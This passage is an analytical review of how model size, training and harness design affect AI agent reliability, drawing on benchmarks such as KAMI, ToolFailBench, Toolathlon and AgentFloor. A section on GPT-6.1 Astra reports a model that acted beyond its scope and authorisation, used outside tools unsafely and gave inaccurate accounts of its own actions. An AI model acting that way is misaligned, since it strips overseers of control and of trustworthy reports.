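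In *SecondChance*, even the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recovered completely in only 16% of attempts without help and 27% with a plan. Among open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B completed more recoveries with a plan than Llama-3.3-70B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B did. The two smaller models belong to newer generations, so this comparison shows that other improvements can outweigh size, not that size is irrelevant. Training alone can improve recovery. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), a model tested from identical starting points corrected 27.2% of failed calls at its next step before further training and 41.4% after it.

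*Recoverability Has a Law* (Vuddanti and Chittiprolu, 2026) concludes that an agent's ability to recover is "not an artifact of model scale or architecture", because a formula linking recovery quality to an efficiency score holds across model sizes. But the formula could hold at every size even if larger models did better on both measures. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, instead describes the still unconfirmed hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are worse at correcting without outside feedback.

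The evidence that size helps is therefore strongest for the period before anything goes wrong. Larger models in a family carried out simple plans for longer and kept better track of what they had seen. Among models without reasoning, larger ones were not less influenced by their own earlier mistakes, and in two older families, a broken tool hurt the performance of larger models at least as much as that of smaller ones. We don't yet know whether larger models are better at repairing their own failed calls. Finding out would require a test that starts every size of one family from the same errors and checks whether each error was fixed.

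## Comparisons across models from different developers

Only comparisons across developers can include the strongest commercial models side by side. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, and measured all four parts of reliability. Because these developers don't publish parameter counts, "larger" and "smaller" in this study refer to product tiers. Five models are in an efficient tier (such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku), four are in a frontier tier (such as GPT-5.5) and six are reasoning models (such as Claude Opus 4.7).

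The agents worked on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, running code or reading files. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the rest. Most agents looked better calibrated without the faulty tasks, because an agent that is rightly confident in its answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

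### Reliability in 15 commercial models

The team ran every task five times, then reran the tasks under changed conditions. The table shows the main measures. The published paper corrects how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency.

| Measure | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Ran each task five times | Low in all models; smaller models often did as well or better |
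| Calibration | Asked the agent afterward how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | Clearly better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Checked whether successes got higher confidence than failures | Better in recent models on τ-bench; flat or worse on GAIA |
| Prompt robustness | Had GPT-4o rephrase each request five ways, with typos and abbreviations | Varied widely between models |
| Fault robustness | Made tool calls fail at random | High in most models |
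| Environment robustness | Renamed data fields and changed date formats | High in most models |
| Safety | Had GPT-4o look for broken rules and rate the harm | Fewer violations in recent models |

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved in higher model tiers, but consistency often declined. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, though they gained less in reliability than in accuracy.

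Better calibration did not always help with deciding which runs to check. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings identified failed runs about as well as random numbers would. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better, and only modestly.

The team mainly concludes that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which capability rose rapidly. Their overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Some of this slow progress comes from how they built the score, an equal average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Fault and environment robustness together make up two-ninths of the score, and most models were already near the maximum on both. Only one-ninth of the score measures whether repeated runs end the same way.

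The high scores for fault robustness need some qualification because the agents probably saw few of the faults. The harness made 20% of tool calls fail, but in the team's pseudocode it then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries would fail for only about a tenth of the faults, so the agent would see an error on roughly 2% of its calls. In a run with ten calls, it would see no errors about four times out of five. This helps explain the contrast with the test by Wang and colleagues, in which models lost around 40% of their accuracy when one function was permanently disabled.

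Sensitivity to wording seems to be a more serious weakness, and it persists in newer models. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to email assistants without changing the task. When users hinted at what they wanted instead of asking for it, GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate fell from 52.7% to 30.3% on one benchmark of 50 conversations and from 90.7% to 80.0% on another of 90 tasks. Formal wording lowered it by 14 and 12 points. The agents mostly left out required actions and did not take more wrong ones. On the first benchmark, the same happened with GPT-5.4 mini and with Kimi K2.6, which comes from a different developer.

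A language model checked that each rewritten request still asked for the same thing, but it may be unclear from a hint whether the user wants the agent to act. Some of the missing actions could therefore be reasonable caution, though this explanation doesn't apply to formally worded requests.

### Are smaller models really more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. A simpler possible explanation is that constant failure counts as perfect consistency, so a small model that always fails a hard task outscores a larger one that solves it half the time. The consistency measure therefore depends on accuracy, although the team describes its measures as independent of it. The team noticed the problem on GAIA, where some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they kept failing them.

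The Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI), which tests routine office work such as handling files, extracting text, and analyzing spreadsheets and databases, shows how large this effect can be. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) reports KAMI scores for 35 configurations of models and hardware. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which created KAMI and wants businesses to adopt it as a standard, so the results deserve independent checking.

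KAMI has 19 question types, each in 30 versions with randomized details so that models can't have memorized the answers. Most models attempted the whole set eight times, for a total of 240 attempts per question type. Roig lists every run's results for two models on 14 of the types. Applying the consistency formula to those results gives the following scores.

| Model | Success rate | Consistency score | Types passed at least 95% of the time | Types passed at most once in 240 attempts |
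|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 0.48 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning on | 58% | 0.47 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off | 44% | 0.91 | 5 | 6 |

Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Qwen3-14B with reasoning off succeeded much less often than Maverick, but its consistency score was nearly twice as high. About two-thirds of the difference in consistency comes from the six question types that Qwen3-14B almost never passed. An operator could have relied on either model for five types of question, so the smaller model's higher consistency score would have had little practical use.

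Turning on reasoning halved Qwen3-14B's consistency score, although the model's size stayed the same. Part of the drop came from an improvement, because the model began to solve some spreadsheet questions that it had failed every time without reasoning. But it also became less dependable on one file task, where its pass rate fell from 96% to 60%.

These scores compare different versions of a question rather than exact reruns, and none of the models in the table were in the study by Rabanser and colleagues, so the scores don't prove that consistent failure explains the pattern in that study. But they show that higher consistency scores for smaller models are weak evidence that those models are more trustworthy. A better comparison would be the share of tasks that each model solves in all five runs, because a model can't raise that share by failing.

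### Size and model generation

KAMI also covers an unusually wide range of model sizes and releases from one developer. The table shows success rates for the Qwen models on all 19 question types. Users could switch reasoning on or off in the original Qwen3 models. In July 2025, the Qwen team replaced several of these with revised versions that work either only with reasoning or only without it. The last column shows the revised versions without reasoning.

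| Parameters | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3, reasoning off | Qwen3, reasoning on | Qwen3, July 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | – | 37.8% | 50.5% | 59.9% |
| 7B or 8B | 41.6% | 49.1% | 62.5% | – |
| 14B | 66.6% | 58.7% | 69.1% | – |
| 32B | 55.9% | 61.6% | 67.6% | – |
| 72B | 71.1% | – | – | – |
| 30B (3B active) | – | 58.1% | 72.7% | 69.6% |
| 235B (22B active) | – | 67.7% | – | 88.4% |

Size clearly matters on these tasks. With reasoning off, the original Qwen3 models that use all their parameters at once improved with each increase in size from 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the Llama 3.1 family, the pass rate was 10.5% for the 8B model and 73.4% for the 70B model. But some exceptions are too large to be chance, such as Qwen2.5-14B beating Qwen2.5-32B by almost 11 percentage points.

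A newer generation was not always better. In the Qwen team's benchmark results, Qwen3-4B outscored Qwen2.5-72B on most tests, including one of tool calling, but on KAMI it was far behind even with reasoning on. Roig states that none of the original Qwen3 models beat Qwen2.5-72B. The table contains one possible exception, the 30B model with reasoning on, which scored 1.6 points higher, though the margins of error overlap slightly.

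The revised models improved substantially without changing size. The 235B model gained about 21 points. The 4B model gained 22, which brought it roughly level with the original 32B model without reasoning. In mid-2025, switching to the revised 4B model would have helped about as much as moving to a model eight times larger.

Reasoning mode had a similar effect. With it on, Qwen3-4B scored 13 points higher but wrote about 14 times as much text per task. Llama 4 Maverick scored 74.6%, barely more than the older Llama 3.1 70B, despite having almost six times as many total parameters. It has far fewer active parameters, so which of the two models is larger depends on which count a researcher uses.

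### Same size, opposite habits

An overall success rate can't show whether two models fail in the same way. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 short tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns a value that deliberately differs from what the model may have memorized, such as a changed stock price. A model that answers from memory gets the task wrong. The other 250 tasks need no tool, although the tools are still available.

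Soni distinguishes four failure types. A model may skip a tool it needs, ignore the tool's result, add invented details to the result, or call a tool when it should answer directly. A rule-based program and two language models labeled each response by majority vote.

| Model | Clean tool use | Skipped tool | Ignored result | Invented details | Needless call on no-tool tasks | Correct on no-tool tasks |
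|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 97.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0% | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3% | 28.5% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 0% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 0% |

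Grok-4.3 had the highest rate of clean tool use, at 86.33%, and it failed mostly by skipping tools. The sharpest contrast is between two models of nearly the same size. On tasks that need no tool, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 98.0% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 8.9%. The Llama model mostly failed these tasks by calling a tool anyway, which Soni counts as a failure even if the answer that follows is right.

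Extra size can reduce one type of failure while another persists. Between the two Llama models, the 70B model ignored tool results about a third as often as the 8B model. But it still made needless calls on more than three-quarters of the tasks that needed no tool, and it skipped needed tools slightly more often than the 8B model. Qwen2.5-7B, a tenth the size of the 70B model, made no needless calls.

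Soni concludes that avoiding needless calls depends on model family and training. Size alone can't explain an 89-point gap between models of the same size. But Soni gave every model the same instructions for a given subject and didn't test whether different instructions would reduce the Llama models' needless calls. Each model also did every task only once in the main comparison, so the results don't measure consistency.

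On KAMI, the ranking of these two 70B-class models reverses, with Llama 3.1 70B about two points ahead of Qwen2.5-72B. Most of KAMI's tasks require tools, so calling them too readily does little harm there. An operator choosing between the two models would need to know how often the agent will get requests it should answer without tools.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

The argument that enough capability must bring reliability applies to calibration as well as consistency, because an agent that always succeeds is perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. Developers could therefore concentrate on capability and expect reliability to follow. Rabanser and colleagues compare this to the argument that a classifier that never makes a mistake is fair, because it can't make more mistakes about one group than another.

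The team replies that current agents are far from perfect and will probably remain so, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. An agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to debug than one whose failures change from run to run. An agent can also do well on a benchmark and then fail when users phrase their requests differently.

The objection is stronger for consistency than this reply suggests. An agent with an average success rate of a can't have a consistency score below (2a − 1)², because squaring numbers and then averaging them never gives less than averaging them and then squaring the result. The lowest possible score is 0.81 at 95% success and 0.96 at 99%. By similar reasoning, pass^8 can't be lower than a^8, which is 66% at 95% success and 92% at 99%. An operator whose tasks never change could reasonably wait for more capable models to improve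 consistency.

However, people often give better models harder work. Every agent has a 50% horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time. A more capable agent has a longer horizon, but it still fails half the time on tasks of that length. Whether reliability will improve without targeted fixes depends partly on whether operators keep the difficulty of the work constant.

Robustness and safety have no similar guarantee. An agent's success rate with one wording doesn't limit how badly it can do with another, and a 1% failure rate could include deleting a customer's database. In the airline tasks, the most capable models from each developer followed the rules most often. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds, which can be costly even if they are rare.

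### Why these comparisons can't isolate size

Models from different developers usually differ in several ways besides size, so a researcher can measure the total difference in their reliability but not how much of it comes from size, a problem called confounding.

In the study by Rabanser and colleagues, the median efficient model came out in October 2024 and the median reasoning model in late 2025. Safety could therefore improve with tier because developers had another year to work on the newer models in the higher tiers. The models also differ in whether they reason before acting, which could affect every measure.

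A trend that matches model size can have other causes. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examines three models whose KAMI scores rise with total parameters, from 58.5% for Granite 4 Small (32 billion) to 92.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion), with Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) in between. But the models come from three different developers, and DeepSeek V3.1 also had extensive reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful behavior. Comparing DeepSeek V3.1 with its predecessor, which has the same architecture, is a better test of the effect of training than any comparison among these three models.

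Using the same harness for every model removes one difference, but it can give an unfair advantage to models that it suits better. Soni ran 22 models and left three of them, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, out of the ranking. One produced garbled output because its text format didn't match the software serving it. The other two completed no tool calls, and for at least one of them, the program that reads tool calls from the model's text may have been part of the cause. If Soni had ranked all three, faults in the software could have looked like evidence that small models are unreliable.

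Giving each model a harness designed for it would avoid mismatches between model and harness, but then the harnesses would differ as well as the models. Neither this nor a shared harness isolates the effect of size. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark and warn that other harnesses could produce quite different reliability profiles.

Statistical adjustment can separate the effects of model size and newer training only if the data include models that break the usual pattern, such as large models with older training and small models with newer training. The Qwen3 results on KAMI include all four combinations of size and training. These are the scores without reasoning.

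| Parameters | Original release | July 2025 revision | Gain from revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 37.8% | 59.9% | 22.1 points |
| 235B (22B active) | 67.7% | 88.4% | 20.7 points |
| Gain from size | 29.9 points | 28.5 points | |

The original 4B model and the revised 235B model differ by about 51 points. Comparing all four models suggests that size accounts for 28 to 30 of those points and the revision for 21 or 22. A researcher who had only those two models might attribute the whole gap to size. The division is approximate because the larger model is a mixture of experts and the Qwen team may have trained the two sizes differently. Outside researchers can't make even an approximate division for closed frontier models, because they don't know the sizes.

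## What failed runs look like, in tests and in deployment

Two models with the same success rate may need different fixes, so it helps to look at their failed runs. Roig read 900 runs from the KAMI benchmark of office tasks by hand for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, 30 for each of three models on ten tasks. The models were Granite 4 Small (32 billion parameters), Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion, 17 billion active) and DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion, 37 billion active), all without reasoning. Roig started without a list of failure types and noted patterns while reading. The table gives the number of successful runs out of 30.

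| Task | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create two files | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Create a tree of folders and files | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Copy two lines from a long text | 24 | 29 | 27 |
| Copy seven lines from a longer text | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| Two figures from one data file | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| Six figures from four data files | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| One figure, with three of four data files irrelevant | 2 | 21 | 30 |
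| One database question (two of four tables needed) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Six database questions | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| One database question (three of six tables needed) | 19 | 19 | 20 |
| All tasks (out of 300) | 146 | 217 | 261 |

### Four recurring failures

Roig groups the failures into four kinds. One is acting on a guess when the agent could easily have checked. In a database task, Granite queried a table called "orders" without looking up which tables existed. An error message led it to the real table, "enterprise_orders", but it then left out the region the question specified and reported a total for all regions. Some wrong guesses produce no error message. When Granite guessed that a region's code was "SW", the query ran normally and returned 0, which Granite reported without checking.

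Another failure is substituting a similar item for one that doesn't exist. When a question was about a company that wasn't in the database, DeepSeek searched for it, correctly concluded that it was missing, and then reported the figures for a company with a similar name instead of the right answer, 0. DeepSeek often mentioned the switch in its working, but anyone who read only the answer file would have missed it. Roig suspects that training models to be helpful encourages this behavior. A hint in the task greatly reduced it.

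Irrelevant data misled all three models. One question asked for the revenue from a product category in one region. The orders table already contained the revenue, but DeepSeek multiplied it by a base price from a table it didn't need.

The remaining kind of failure is a breakdown partway through a task. In one run, Maverick had answered five of six database questions when it began printing fragments such as "-directory" and "Returns:". It repeated them over 1,000 times and never finished. Load is not always a good explanation for such failures, though Roig describes them as fragility under load. Granite once failed to create two files, the easiest task, because it left a closing brace off its tool call and could not correct this in 19 further attempts. Maverick also began repeating itself in 14 runs of the four-file task, and Roig found no clear trigger.

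### How much size explains

Roig concludes that size alone does not predict reliability, citing the four-file task, where Maverick succeeded twice and Granite once. But that task is not typical, since Maverick succeeded 22 times with a single data file, while Granite never did, and Maverick was well ahead on the two database tasks that weren't near ties. Over all ten tasks, the models rank in order of total parameters, though they also differ in developer and training.

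Granite and Maverick nearly tied on the four-file task but failed in different ways. Granite usually read the files and estimated the answers instead of calculating them with Python. Maverick wrote Python, but half of its 28 failed runs ended in repetition. In 12 failed runs, some of which also ended in repetition, it misread a request for orders above a value such as 24,734 as a request for order numbers above 24,734. An instruction to use Python might therefore help Granite but not Maverick.

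The question with three irrelevant tables is the best evidence of a weakness that size does not remove. DeepSeek has about 21 times as many parameters as Granite and succeeded only once more in 30 runs. But a sample this small would more often than not fail to reveal a true difference of 20 points, and the failures were not all alike. Unnecessary multiplication explains all ten of DeepSeek's failures, while in four of Granite's eleven the model instead decided that a table it needed was missing. Maverick sometimes wrote "null" where the grader expected 0, and Roig admits that the task hadn't specified which to use. The column name, "ORDER_AMT", may also have contributed to the multiplication errors, because an order amount can mean a quantity, which would need multiplying by a price.

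The harness also caused some failures. It allowed only one tool call per turn, but an update had accidentally removed that rule from the instructions. Maverick usually tried several calls at once and lost at least one of its 20 turns before it adapted. In some runs of the four-file task, it ran out of turns.

Roig also concludes that recovery predicts success better than getting things right the first time. In 21 of Maverick's 22 successes with a single data file, the model first guessed a wrong column name, noticed an implausible result such as an average age of 0, and corrected its code. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly finds that the main problem is often that agents don't correct a mistake, even after other agents offer the right answer. But Roig did not test the claim about recovery statistically, and any run that contains an error and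 still succeeds counts as a recovery by definition. No second person labeled the runs, and some judgments conflict. The paper's written summary describes Maverick's recovery as sometimes much weaker than Granite's, while one of its tables rates Maverick higher at correcting itself after an error message.

### Can a language model classify the failures?

Larger studies usually have a language model sort the runs. The best-known scheme is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues developed in 2025 for systems of several agents working together. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 runs from seven software frameworks into 14 failure types in three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that MAST's automatic labels are 94% accurate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 against human experts. Kappa measures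 agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.

Roig also tried automated reading, using Claude and other models, but gave it up because the findings sounded plausible and often did not hold up when checked. Choosing from a fixed list is probably easier than discovering new patterns. But in *MAESTRO* (2026), several language models judging the same answers disagreed about why runs had failed, even with fixed definitions. People disagree too, especially over detailed labels. In *Understanding Communication Failures*, agreement between human annotators was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for narrow ones, on a scale where 1 means identical labels. Small differences between two models' failure profiles may therefore reflect the labeling rather than the models.

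Category names can also suggest the wrong cause. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations, puts misalignment between agents at 32.3%. But that category includes drifting off the task and failing to ask for clarification, both of which can happen with a single agent.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) grouped the failures from 27 papers into six clusters and were somewhat reassured that separate research teams had arrived at similar categories. That is fair where the teams worked independently, but some taxonomies borrow from others. For example, Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists fifteen failure types drawn from earlier literature, and several, such as step repetition, have the same names as in MAST.

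MAST's developers go further and argue, in a passage quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better base models will not be enough to remove all the failures in their scheme. They may be right, but failure counts can't establish this because they describe only the models that produced the runs. To find out which failures remain, researchers would have to test better models in the same systems.

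### Tasks a model solves only sometimes

A single failed run doesn't show whether the agent was incapable of the task or unlucky. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, tried to separate these cases with data from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. The tasks use software such as Gmail and Notion and take about 20 turns of tool calls. Across the 2,286 model-task pairs with three runs, the model succeeded every time in 12.5%, never in 65.0% and sometimes in 22.5%.

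With only three runs, the sorting is rough. A model with a 20% chance of success on a task will fail all three runs about half the time, so some of the pairings that never succeeded probably belong in the mixed group. The table gives results for five of the models. The third column of figures is the difference between the first two.

| Model | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all three times | Tasks solved only sometimes |
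|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.4% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning on | 54.6% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 33.0% | 5.7% | 27.3% |
| o3 | 26.8% | 10.3% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6% | 0% | 7.6% |

Claude and DeepSeek solved nearly the same share of tasks at least once, but Claude had almost twice as many tasks that it solved on every attempt. Lee finds that weaker models are inconsistent on a larger fraction of the tasks they can solve. As a share of all tasks, however, inconsistent results are least common for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest model, so it has the least to gain from a fix aimed at inconsistency.

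Lee attributes mixed results to agents drifting away from the tools that successful runs normally use. For each task, Lee lists the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. A run's adherence is the number of listed tools it used, divided by the number of different tools on the list and in the run combined. For a task about creating a GitHub milestone, the list has three tools, which fetch data, write a file and declare the task done. A run that used the first two and one unlisted tool would score 2/4, or 0.5. Lee calls the list a path, but the measure ignores the order of the calls. Measures that included order gave similar but weaker results.

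In the mixed group, successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. Lee estimates that a gap of this size corresponds to a chance of success 5.3 percentage points higher. Successful runs had higher adherence in about 60% of the pairings. Drift, as Lee measures it, therefore seems to explain a modest part of the inconsistency.

Tool choice may explain less about why runs fail than it appears to, because Lee's causal argument has a weakness. Comparing runs of one model on one task removes differences in ability and difficulty, leaving only the randomness in how the model generates text. Lee assumes that this randomness is unrelated to which runs were going to succeed. That is plausible, but it shows only that chance separated the successes from the failures, and chance affects much more than tool choice. For example, an agent that happens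 to misread a file may start trying unusual tools and also fail, both because of the misreading. Lee acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between runs could cause both the unusual tool use and the failure.

Failure could also cause low adherence, because an agent that gets stuck for any reason will not reach the tools that write the answer and declare the task done. In one failed run of the milestone task, the agent made the same first five choices as in a successful run, then fetched a page in the wrong format and made 32 more unlisted calls without writing the file. The timing fits this explanation. Halfway through the runs, Lee could not tell successful runs from failed ones by their adherence, and the gap became clear only at the end. Lee interprets this as gradual drift and adds that after an unlisted call, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unlisted too.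 But a stuck agent would produce the same kind of streak.

Lee proposes restarting the lowest-adherence third of runs once they are three-quarters complete. This should help only the mixed group, because a model that always succeeds has no failures to prevent and one that can't do the task would fail again. Lee projects that restarts would raise the success rate of the affected runs from 44.9% to 53.7%, but did not test this. The projection assumes that a restarted run would match the adherence of successful runs, which a restart alone can't ensure. Fresh runs in the mixed group succeed about 49% of the time on average, so an ordinary rerun might produce only half of the projected gain. In deployment, a run's total length also isn't known in advance, so a harness couldn't identify the three-quarters point.

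Other fixes might help with tasks that a model never solves. Granite failed all 30 runs with a single data file because it never used Python. Lee's scheme would class that as a lack of capability, but an instruction to use Python might be enough to fix the failures.

### Fixes in deployed agents

Companies that run agents mostly rely on simpler precautions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use between April and November 2025. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. Some agents could read company systems but not change them, and others had to pass checks in a test environment first. Of the 31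 respondents who described how they evaluated their agents, 74% relied on people to check the output.

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability through the design of the whole system rather than through advances in models. But 17 of the 20 teams used closed models, mostly the strongest they could get, because the cost was small compared with the wages of the experts involved. Even with these models, the teams still thought the precautions necessary. Fourteen of the 20 teams did not train their models further, partly because they would have to repeat the training whenever the developer released a new version. A new version can also break an agent whose instructions suit the old one, so at least one team kept older models running.

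The study can't show how well any of these precautions work, because it includes only systems that reached production or a pilot, and abandoned projects may have had the same step limits. Measuring a limit's effect would require comparing similar agents with and without one, or the same agent before and after adding one. It would also require counting errors separately from the harm they cause, since a person who reviews every fifth step may catch mistakes without making them rarer. Some teams run A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a system and could provide such a comparison, but the study reports which methods teams use and doesn't measure how much each one helps.

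### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A fix for one failure may also make another worse. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

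According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. An operator who tracked only completed tasks might have considered the new model an improvement.

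This is a counterexample to the idea that more capable models will also be safer, and it runs against Rabanser and colleagues' finding that recent models tended to break fewer rules. It is hard to know how much weight to give it, because the press accounts all draw on a Wall Street Journal report and include no failure rates. OpenAI also has not said whether the model differed in size from GPT-6 Astra.

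OpenAI will keep the same base model, look for the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The company evidently thinks training can correct the problems. Running the shelved and retrained versions through the same tests would show whether it is right, as long as the tests also count the tasks each version abandons too early.

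## AgentFloor: sizes, failure types and fixes compared in one experiment

Most studies of agent failures either compare models or test a fix. In AgentFloor, published in May 2026, Karmakar and Chatterjee did both and also sorted failed runs by type, so their data can show whether a fix helps the models that have the matching failure. They conclude that the effects of fixes are "model-specific rather than universal". Their experiment supports this less firmly than the wording suggests, though the conclusion may well be true.

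The benchmark has 30 tasks, five in each of six tiers, and eight simulated tools that always respond in the same way. The first tier needs no tools, the second needs one, and the third needs two in sequence. The next two require more coordination, and the harder one also involves combining several sources and recovering from problems. Tasks in the last tier, long planning, take 8 to 12 tool calls, and the agent must respect a step limit and other constraints throughout.

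AgentFloor tested GPT-5 and 16 open models, which ranged from 0.27 billion to 32 billion parameters, in 16,542 scored runs. Each open model had 125 baseline runs per tier, and GPT-5 had at least 45.

### Size and overall success

The table shows GPT-5 and eight of the open models.

| Model | Parameters | All tasks | One tool | Two tools in sequence | Long planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | not published | 59.9% | 98% | 82% | 10% |
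| Gemma 4 26B | 26B | 59.9% | 96% | 72% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8B | 55.2% | 84% | 84% | 16% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4B | 49.3% | 76% | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 48.1% | 96% | 72% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 48.0% | 92% | 84% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 40.7% | 76% | 64% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24B | 37.5% | 93% | 16% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 14B | 18.8% | 24% | 28% | 4% |

Gemma 4 26B tied with GPT-5 overall. The paired difference was 0.4 points, with a 90% interval of −4.0 to +5.1, well inside the 10-point margin the team had set in advance. Gemma, run on the team's own Mac, cost about a fifteenth as much per successful task as GPT-5.

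In long planning, GPT-5 succeeded 10% of the time, Ministral 8B succeeded 16% of the time, and Gemma never succeeded. The intervals for GPT-5 and Ministral 8B overlap. Karmakar and Chatterjee think GPT-5, the frontier model, keeps an advantage in long planning, but the data show an advantage only over Gemma, not over open models in general.

Across the 16 open models, the rank correlation between size and success is about 0.51, calculated from the published overall scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that a larger model always did better, and 0 would mean there was no such tendency. Much of the correlation comes from the three smallest models, which had three of the four lowest scores. Among the 13 models with at least 2 billion parameters, it falls to about 0.18. So on this benchmark, knowing that a model has 20 billion parameters rather than 4 billion would help little in predicting its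 score.

With only 13 models, though, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.7. The estimate also depends on how size is measured. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture of experts with only 3.8 billion active parameters, according to Google's announcement, *Gemma 4*. Ranking it by active parameters changes the estimate from 0.18 to about −0.1.

Two poor results from large models matter even more. Ministral 14B scored 36 points below Ministral 8B, and Mistral Small used one tool almost perfectly but did very badly when it needed two. Without these two models, the correlation from 2 billion parameters upward rises to about 0.50. There are independent reasons to suspect the software in this case, but it would be bad practice to drop results only because they look wrong.

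One reason is how Mistral made the Ministral models. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), it cut its 24B model down to 14 billion parameters and trained the result to imitate the original. It then cut down an intermediate version of the 14B model to make the 8B one, and made the 3B the same way. All three sizes had the same kind of further training. In Mistral's own tests, the 14B model beat the 8B one on Arena Hard, a test of answers to difficult requests (55.1 against 50.9), and on mathematics (90.4% against 87.6%). None of these tests covered tool calling, so the 14B model could have a real weakness there, but it would be odd for it to be so much worse than a smaller model derived from it.

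Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect that Mistral Small's tool-call format did not match what their software expected. Such faults are common enough to take seriously. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), Phi-4-mini rarely made tool calls in its native format. It often wrote the call as Python code inside an explanation, and some of its other attempts began with a doubled marker that the decoder could not parse. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the wording of the request also affected tool use, with a 24B Mistral Small model calling tools in 28% to 90% of cases on one set of tasks.

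A faulty tool format can't easily explain why Ministral 14B also trailed the 8B model, 49% to 75%, on the tier that needs no tools. A broader fault in how the software ran the model could explain its results with and without tools, as could a real deficit in the model. Rerunning the 14B model with different serving software would be an easy way to find out.

The Qwen3 models are a better guide to the effect of size because they come from one family. Their overall scores rose from 29.2% at 0.6B parameters to 33.6% at 1.7B, 40.7% at 8B and 48.0% at 14B, then barely changed at 32B (48.1%). Gemma 4 also improved, from 46.0% for its small "effective 4B" version to 59.9% for the 26B. AgentFloor's results are compatible with size helping within a family, even though size is a poor way to choose between families.

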